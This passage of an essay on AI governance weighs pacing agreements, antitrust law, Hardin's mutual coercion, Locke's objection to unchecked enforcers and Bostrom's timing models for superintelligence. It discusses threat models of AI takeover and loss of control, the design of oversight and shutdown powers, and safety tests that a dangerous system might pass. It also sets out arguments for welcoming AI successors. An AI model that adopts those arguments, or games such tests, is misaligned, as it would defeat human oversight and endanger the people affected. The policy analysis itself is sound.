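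Mondaq also notes that the 2014 statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Even in an assurance game, pacing depends on companies knowing their rivals' plans for the next year, so that each can tell whether the others will hold back. But antitrust officials are especially wary of competitors who exchange such plans, because a cartel needs the same information.

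A public body could avoid the difficulty by acting as an intermediary between the companies. Each company would report its plans to officials in confidence, and the officials would tell all of them only whether any planned to exceed a certain level of capability. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the American government used the Defense Production Act to let competing medical suppliers coordinate while antitrust officials monitored them. That arrangement was meant to increase supply, whereas a pacing agreement would restrict it. Congress would probably have to authorise a pacing agreement explicitly.

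Supervised talks would also lack a penalty. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. Supervised talks could be enough if the race is an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma a company would do best to attend them and keep racing.

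### Why a cartel fits Hardin's phrase

Suppose Alder and Birch agree to raise their premiums instead of restoring their reviewers. Each would do best by undercutting the other, but both do better if neither does than if both do. The payoffs can be the same as in the first table, with "keeps its premiums high" in place of "keeps its checks". An enforceable penalty would free both companies from a competition that neither can leave on its own. As far as the companies are concerned, Hardin's argument applies equally to the price pact and the review pact.

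The difference lies in what happens to the policyholders. In the earlier example, a million policyholders each saved $20 a year by doing without human review, but each also faced an average loss of $100 from wrongful refusals. Suppose that review would prevent all of those refusals:

| What the insurers agree to do | Rise in each premium | Average loss prevented | Effect on the average policyholder |
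|---|---|---|---|
| Charge more | $50 | $0 | −$50 |
| Restore review at cost | $20 | $100 | +$80 |
| Restore review and charge more | $90 | $100 | +$10 |

The last pact is the troublesome one. Policyholders are better off with it than without it, so the insurers can truthfully say that everyone has gained. But the insurers can take $70 of a possible $80 because nobody else was present when they set the terms. If policyholders or their representatives had a vote, they would ask for review at $20. Similarly, an AI pact to slow down might protect subscribers from a disaster while the companies kept charging full price for older models.

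The layoff model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas leads to the same conclusion. Their tax on each automated task equals the loss it causes other firms, which is 0.576 with ten firms. The tax would fall to 0.32 if the ten merged into two, and to zero if they merged into one, because there would be no other firms to harm. Judged by the owners' combined earnings, merging all ten firms is as good a remedy as the tax. However, the model holds prices fixed, so it leaves out the main fear about monopolies, which is that they raise prices.

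Automation can also meet that standard while doing far more harm than good to the people involved. In the same example, when the AI system costs 0.3 per task, the ten firms together gain 0.06 from each task they automate, while the workers who used to do it lose 0.8 after counting what they recover elsewhere. A monopolist or a perfectly disciplined cartel would automate the task because doing so is efficient for the firms, but that efficiency would not give it the right to decide for the workers. The firms' gains can show that they have a reason to accept a rule, but not that the rule is legitimate.

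Hardin's full formula requires agreement from a majority of the people affected, and the members of a cartel are only some of them. Labour unions are a harder case, because they are also agreements among people on one side of a market. But a union has to bargain with an employer, who can refuse its terms, and workers usually have less power than the companies they face. Four AI companies that agree to slow down do not have to bargain with their subscribers. The legislature also decided openly that unions should have the exemption.

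### Telling a public rule from a private pact

The Supreme Court has had to decide when a restraint on competition counts as the state's own policy. North Carolina let a board regulate dentistry, and most of the board's members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. When shops whitened teeth for less than dentists charged, the board told them to stop. In 2015 the Court held that the board was not exempt from antitrust law, because no disinterested official supervised it. In a 1980 case from California, wine producers set the prices that merchants had to charge, and the state enforced those prices without reviewing them. The Court described this as private price fixing under a "gauzy cloak of state involvement".

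These rulings concern state governments, but their reasoning suggests what to ask about a rule on AI. People outside the industry should settle its terms, and someone independent should be able to penalise a breach. The case of the engineers suggests another question. The society could have punished engineers who did shoddy work, but it banned talk of fees, so a rule should aim at the danger and leave companies free to compete in every other way. It should also be a minimum that any company may exceed, unlike the carmakers' pact, and newcomers should be able to meet it on the same terms as the companies already there. The three arrangements of 2026 do differently on these points:

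| | Talks under a waiver | White House accord | A law on Amodei's November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who settles the terms** | The companies, since officials need not take part | The president and the companies | Congress |
| **What it restricts** | Possibly the pace of development itself | How companies manage and audit themselves | Unsafe models, and the use of new models to build the next |
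| **Newcomers** | Depend on an invitation | Not among the six signatories | Must meet the same standards, which may weigh more heavily on them |
| **Independent penalty** | None | None | Officials can stop training or release |

Talks under a waiver come closest to a cartel, especially if they cover the pace of development. Talks limited to technical faults could be harmless, but they would probably not need the waiver. The accord is neither a cartel nor mutual coercion, because the signatories did not agree to produce less and nobody can penalise them for breaking it.

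The law would fully qualify as mutual coercion. According to Mynavi News, Amodei would let states pass stricter rules in many areas, so the federal law would set a minimum. He would also keep companies liable for harm caused by their own carelessness, even if they had obeyed every AI regulation. This partly answers the subscribers' complaint, since a company could not use collective restraint as an excuse.

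A vote in Congress would not be enough by itself, as the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933 showed. The Act let trade associations draft codes for their own industries, and once President Roosevelt signed a code, it had the force of law and shielded the companies from antitrust suits. Industries produced more than 500 codes in two years. Many banned child labour and limited working hours, as Mill's workers might have wished, but many also restricted output or kept prices up. The Supreme Court struck the system down in 1935, partly because Congress had given away its power to make law. A pacing law that told officials to adopt whatever standards the leading companies agreed on would repeat that mistake.

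Congress would have to write at least the main standards itself, or delegate them to officials required to answer objections from customers, workers and smaller companies. It may soon have more reason to try. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the outlook for AI regulation to change when the Democrats take control of both chambers in January, though the White House may resist.

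## When the remedy could be worse than the race

A pacing law with real penalties would let officials halt work at some of the world's richest companies. They might use that power badly, or keep it after the danger had passed. The argument's sixth premise is that the rule and its enforcer together are better than the race. Hardin defended imperfect remedies by saying that "Injustice is preferable to total ruin." Few people would disagree if both were certain, but a race only makes ruin more likely, and a rule may fail to prevent it. Deciding whether the rule is better than the race therefore requires estimating how likely ruin is, how much the rule would reduce that chance, and how bad the injustice would be.

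Suppose a disaster counts as a loss of 100, and a worldwide pacing rule would halve the chance of one. The rule is certain to cause a loss of 3 through inspections and delayed benefits. It also carries a 5 per cent chance that its enforcer becomes a lasting tyranny, a loss of 60, which adds another 3 on average.

| Chance of disaster in the race | Expected loss from the race | Expected loss under the rule | Better choice |
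|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 8.5 | The race |
| 12% | 12 | 12 | Neither |
| 20% | 20 | 16 | The rule |

If the chance of tyranny is 20 per cent instead of 5, the rule is better only when the chance of disaster is above 30 per cent. Two people who agree about the dangers of AI can therefore disagree about the rule because one trusts governments less.

Hardin was defending private property and inheritance, whose injustices people had centuries to observe. Nobody has experience of superintelligence or of a worldwide enforcer, so any estimate of the harm either would do is a guess.

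The rule on Alder's physicians is much easier to defend. Review costs each policyholder $20 and prevents an average loss of $100, and a state insurance regulator is unlikely to become a tyranny.

### Locke's lions

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) argues against absolute monarchy because the king can settle his subjects' quarrels with one another, but nobody can settle their quarrels with him. Locke thought people would be foolish to protect themselves from polecats and foxes and yet "think it safety, to be devoured by lions". He did not mention Hobbes in the passage, but the objection applies to Hobbes's sovereign, who makes no covenant with his subjects and so can never break one.

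Locke argued that a man at the mercy of a ruler with 100,000 soldiers is worse off than a man at the mercy of 100,000 separate people. He can resist separate people one at a time or find allies among them because they want different things, whereas the ruler's soldiers act together and his subjects have given up their means of defence. Locke also described how early peoples trusted some good man with unlimited power, then found that his successors were worse. So people should consider who may later hold a power, as well as who will hold it first.

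An authority able to monitor and halt advanced computing everywhere could be more dangerous than the race it was meant to stop. Newspapers, hospitals and opposition parties use data centres too, and an official who can switch off a dangerous training run may be able to switch off their computers. If the authority kept developing AI itself, it would have no rival in the technology it denied to everyone else. Earlier tyrants needed soldiers, clerks and informers, who could refuse to obey. Crowe wrote in 1969 that a state could not keep coercing its people if about a tenth of them actively resisted, unless it was willing to commit genocide. Whatever the true figure, more people would have to resist a government whose AI did the work of police and censors.

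Hobbes would reply that any power strong enough to protect people is also strong enough to oppress them, and that having no such power is worse. Locke wanted a government too, but one that ruled by published laws, separated making laws from carrying them out, and could lose its authority if it betrayed the people's trust. Whether his objection defeats a pacing rule depends on whether an enforcer with those limits could still stop a determined company or state.

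### When a lion might be necessary

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that some technologies might justify extraordinary powers. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it unless that civilisation has unusually strong institutions.

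In his main example, anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not get rid of those materials. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and did not care about punishment, the world would have about 8,000 such people, and no fine or prison sentence would deter them. A government would have to catch each one before he acted.

Bostrom imagines policing individuals through a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI checks the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. At $140 a person per year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's output. It would not stop states from racing one another, so Bostrom thinks some dangers would also require a global authority that states could not defy. He includes AI among the technologies that might one day give an advantage to whichever state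 struck first.

Bostrom adds that people may have to build these powers before they need them, because a surveillance system takes years to set up and a dangerous discovery could spread in days. A government could build the system and leave it mostly unused, though he acknowledges that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would itself be risky. He claims only that the possibility of a black ball is one reason to build the system, which other reasons might outweigh.

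This argument differs from Hardin's. Bostrom says that one superpower could, in theory, protect the world from black balls by imposing safety on everyone else. The danger would then justify the coercion, even if no one had agreed to it.

Bostrom himself warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government controlled by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* (2022), the writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that a global surveillance state might not reduce the risk of catastrophe and could even increase it. He thinks that fast, broad technological progress can make a black ball less likely. In the discussion of that piece, he conceded that Bostrom was offering only one reason among others, but still rejected it. The economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of Bostrom's paper in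 *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018). He doubted that the world is becoming more vulnerable and warned against relying too much on governance.

How long a tyranny lasts matters as much as how likely it is. One with a 2 per cent chance of falling each year lasts 50 years on average. Past tyrannies fell to revolts, foreign armies or quarrels over who would rule next. A worldwide enforcer would have no foreign rivals and could see a revolt coming. If its chance of falling were 0.1 per cent a year, it would last 1,000 years on average. Someone who thinks a tyranny that long is as bad as the disaster should count it as a loss of 100 instead of 60, which raises the break-even chance of disaster in the first example from 12 to 16 per cent.

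### What a delay costs

Even an enforcer that never abused its power would make people wait for the benefits of AI. If AI would make the world economy 10 per cent larger, a year's delay costs a tenth of a year's output, or more than $10 trillion. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) is more concerned with lives. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

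Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so about 1,400 years left. Launching therefore raises life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97 per cent. Few people would accept a 96 per cent chance of immediate death on these terms, and Bostrom allows that extra years may matter less to people who already expect many. But adjusting for this, with a degree of caution taken from health economics, lowers the limit only to about 93 per cent. The assumed lifespan affects the limit far more, which would be 33 per cent if superintelligence added only 20 years.

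The choice between a race and a pacing rule is mostly about timing, which Bostrom's next model covers. Suppose a person's chance of dying each year is *m* before superintelligence and *m*₁ after it, and safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe at a continuous rate *r*. To live as long as possible on average, people should wait until that risk has fallen to

(*m* − *m*₁)/(*m* + *r*)

Bostrom sets *m* at 2.5 per cent, which gives an average of 40 more years, and *m*₁ at about 0.07 per cent. The best waiting times are then:

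| Risk of catastrophe today | Risk falls 5% a year | Risk falls 20% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 3.2 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 8.8 years | 7.3 years | 3.9 years |

People gain little by waiting if safety research is slow, and they don't need to wait long if it is fast. Caring less about distant years lengthens the wait slightly. For example, discounting the future by 3 per cent a year raises the 3.2 years in the middle of the table to 3.7.

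However, the model overstates how many people die during a short delay. It assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, but at 170,000 deaths a day, the figure is about 62 million, or roughly 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. For most people, the death rate in their age group stays low until they are much older. With a death rate near today's, the formula implies waiting until the risk is about 3 per cent instead of 10, which in the middle case takes about eight and a half years instead of three.

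The best wait also differs from person to person. In that middle case, someone with about five years to live should want to launch at once, because the formula gives them a limit of 47 per cent, while a healthy 40-year-old should want to wait more than a decade. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Hardin's "people affected" may therefore disagree about a pacing rule even if they agree on every fact about AI.

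Defenders of delay can reply that extinction is permanent, while a delay takes up only a small part of humanity's future. If people could otherwise survive for another million years, a ten-year delay would take up one part in 100,000 of that time, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.001 percentage points. Bostrom leaves future generations out of his calculations. In his preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned a separate analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, and that anyone choosing a timeline would need to consider such factors. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, but that selfish people should accept even more. If so, company leaders who think only of their own survival will move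 faster than is best for humanity.

In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish statistician Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his models do not by themselves support any policy.

The reply about lost time doesn't help people who die waiting. A two-year pause could lead to up to 124 million deaths if AI would have prevented every death in those years. That is about 1.5 per cent of everyone alive, so a pause that lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points would still save more existing people than would die because of it. The reply also holds only if the delay ends. Bostrom warns that a moratorium could become permanent if each new group of decision-makers found its own reason to postpone the launch. The loss of AI's benefits would then be irreversible too, as would the harm from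 a tyranny that nobody could overthrow.

Bostrom advises moving quickly until superintelligence is possible, then pausing for months or a few years before using it fully. Researchers would learn most once they could study the real system, so a delay at that stage would improve safety more than an earlier one. But a company would then be very close to a decisive lead, and so most tempted to break the pause. A government that waited until then to create an enforcer might be too late.

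### People who would welcome AI successors

Some people do not think AI replacing humanity would be a loss. The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants in *Mind Children* (1988). The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession by AI instead of resisting it. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), by the philosopher Derek Shiller, argues that if we could create artificial beings with much better lives than ours, we should bring about our own extinction so that they could have the planet's resources.

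In the earlier game about building superintelligence, winning was worth 1 and losing control −9, so a side that expected its rival to pause did best to pause too if the chance of losing control was above 10 per cent. Someone who values an AI takeover at 1 would build however high that chance was, because building is worth 1 to him whether or not control is lost. The race does not leave him worse off by his own standards, so the argument's first premise is false for him, and the argument gives him no reason of his own to accept the rule.

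Many people who welcome succession in principle would still care which AI succeeded us. An AI that felt nothing, or that suffered, would not meet Shiller's condition. If someone values half of all takeovers at 1 and the other half at −9, the average is −4, and the highest risk of takeover they would accept rises only from 10 to 20 per cent. If haste made bad successors more likely, they would have their own reason to want a pacing rule. The first premise fails only for people who would be satisfied with whatever the race produced.

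Anyone who wants to bind those people has to appeal to the harm they might do to others. Mill held in *On Liberty* that society may use force against an adult to prevent such harm, but not for his own good. A man who accepts his own replacement cannot accept it on behalf of his neighbours, which is a good reason to stop him from building an AI that might kill them, even if he gains nothing from the rule. But the coercion is no longer mutual in Hardin's sense, because he has not agreed to it. He is in the same position as Cedar, which was bound for its patients' sake.

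A rule meant to prevent harm requires evidence of danger to others and covers fewer cases. It would not justify silencing Moravec or Sutton, and it would not clearly forbid a peaceful succession in which people freely chose, over several centuries, to have fewer children and leave the world to AI. Someone who wanted to prevent that would have to argue that humanity's survival is valuable in itself, even if nobody alive wanted it.

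Supporters of succession can object that the rule also harms the artificial minds it prevents from existing. A natural reply, that beings who never exist cannot be harmed, also weakens the case for delay based on future human generations, since a catastrophe would prevent them from existing too. An argument based on the people alive now is safer, because they would lose their lives whatever the value of their successors.

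### What it costs to restrain the enforcer

A company that is ahead can pause without an enforcer, using its lead to take extra care until a rival catches up. Bostrom finds this kind of pause attractive, but leads in AI last only a few months. A longer pause needs an authority to enforce it, and every limit on that authority makes it less effective.

Locke thought even absolute power could be confined to its purpose. In his example, a sergeant may order a soldier to march up to a cannon but cannot make him hand over a penny. Similarly, inspectors could have the power to stop a training run within an hour but no right to read the files in the data centre. Without the files, though, they would find it harder to tell a forbidden training run from another large computing job, such as a weather forecast.

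A narrow rule may also stop working as technology improves. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, in about nine years a single chip could do what takes 30,000 chips now. An enforcer limited to large data centres would miss it, and one that tried to detect it would have to watch ordinary computers, as in Bostrom's Panopticon. A pacing rule can therefore stay narrow only for a while, and people would need to use that time well.

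The rule should also bind the enforcer. Locke thought lawmakers would take more care over laws they had to obey themselves. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, where the public can see less of it. But without an exemption, a government could not build a forbidden system to help it catch companies that had built one.

Dividing the power to shut down a project makes abuse harder. Bostrom suggests that a surveillance system should require permission from several independent parties before it operates. Suppose each of three bodies would approve nine in ten justified shutdowns and one in five abusive ones:

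| Who has to approve | Justified shutdowns that go ahead | Abusive shutdowns that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One body | 90% | 20% |
| Any two of the three | 97% | 10% |
| All three | 73% | 1% |

Requiring two of the three bodies to approve a shutdown prevents more abuse and blocks fewer justified shutdowns than relying on one body. Requiring all three nearly eliminates abuse but blocks more than a quarter of justified shutdowns. These figures assume that the bodies decide independently. If the same president can dismiss the members of all three, they may be little better than one. Several bodies would also take longer to decide than one, so a government might let any one of them stop a project for two weeks and require a second to extend the order.

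If an order stays in force during an appeal, a company may lose its business because of a mistake, but if the court suspends the order, a dangerous project may finish before the judge decides. Much of the evidence might also be secret. Between 1979 and 2012, the American court that authorises secret surveillance refused only about a dozen of more than 30,000 government applications. Careful preparation by officials may partly explain this, but the court usually heard only the government's side. An independent advocate with access to the evidence would make an appeal fairer, though one more person would then know how to build the dangerous system.

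An expiry date forces supporters of a rule to justify it again. Roman dictators traditionally served for at most six months, but Sulla took the office with no fixed term in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar later became dictator for life. Legislatures can also renew a power out of habit. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress passed surveillance powers that were due to expire in 2005, and it kept extending some of them until 2020. A rule can also lapse too early. If it needs renewal every year and each vote has a 90 per cent chance of passing, the rule has only a 39 per cent chance of lasting ten years. Companies might also stockpile chips and develop better methods while they waited for the rule to lapse, and then race faster than before.

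A threshold for lifting the rule sets out in advance what evidence would end it. This helps prevent a permanent ban and gives companies a reason to invest in safety. But the evidence will come from tests, which can mislead. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe has a 20 per cent chance of failing each test. It would pass three tests in a row about half the time. Requiring ten passes in a row would reduce that to 11 per cent, but a much safer system, with a 2 per cent risk, would fail at least one of the ten tests 18 per cent of the time.

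A rule with an expiry date ends unless lawmakers renew it, while a rule with a threshold stays in force until companies meet it. A legislature could choose between them by judging whether ending a power too early would do more damage than keeping it too long. The power to shut down projects is the easiest to abuse, so it should expire soon. Inspections and incident reports would do less harm if abused, so they could continue until companies met the threshold.
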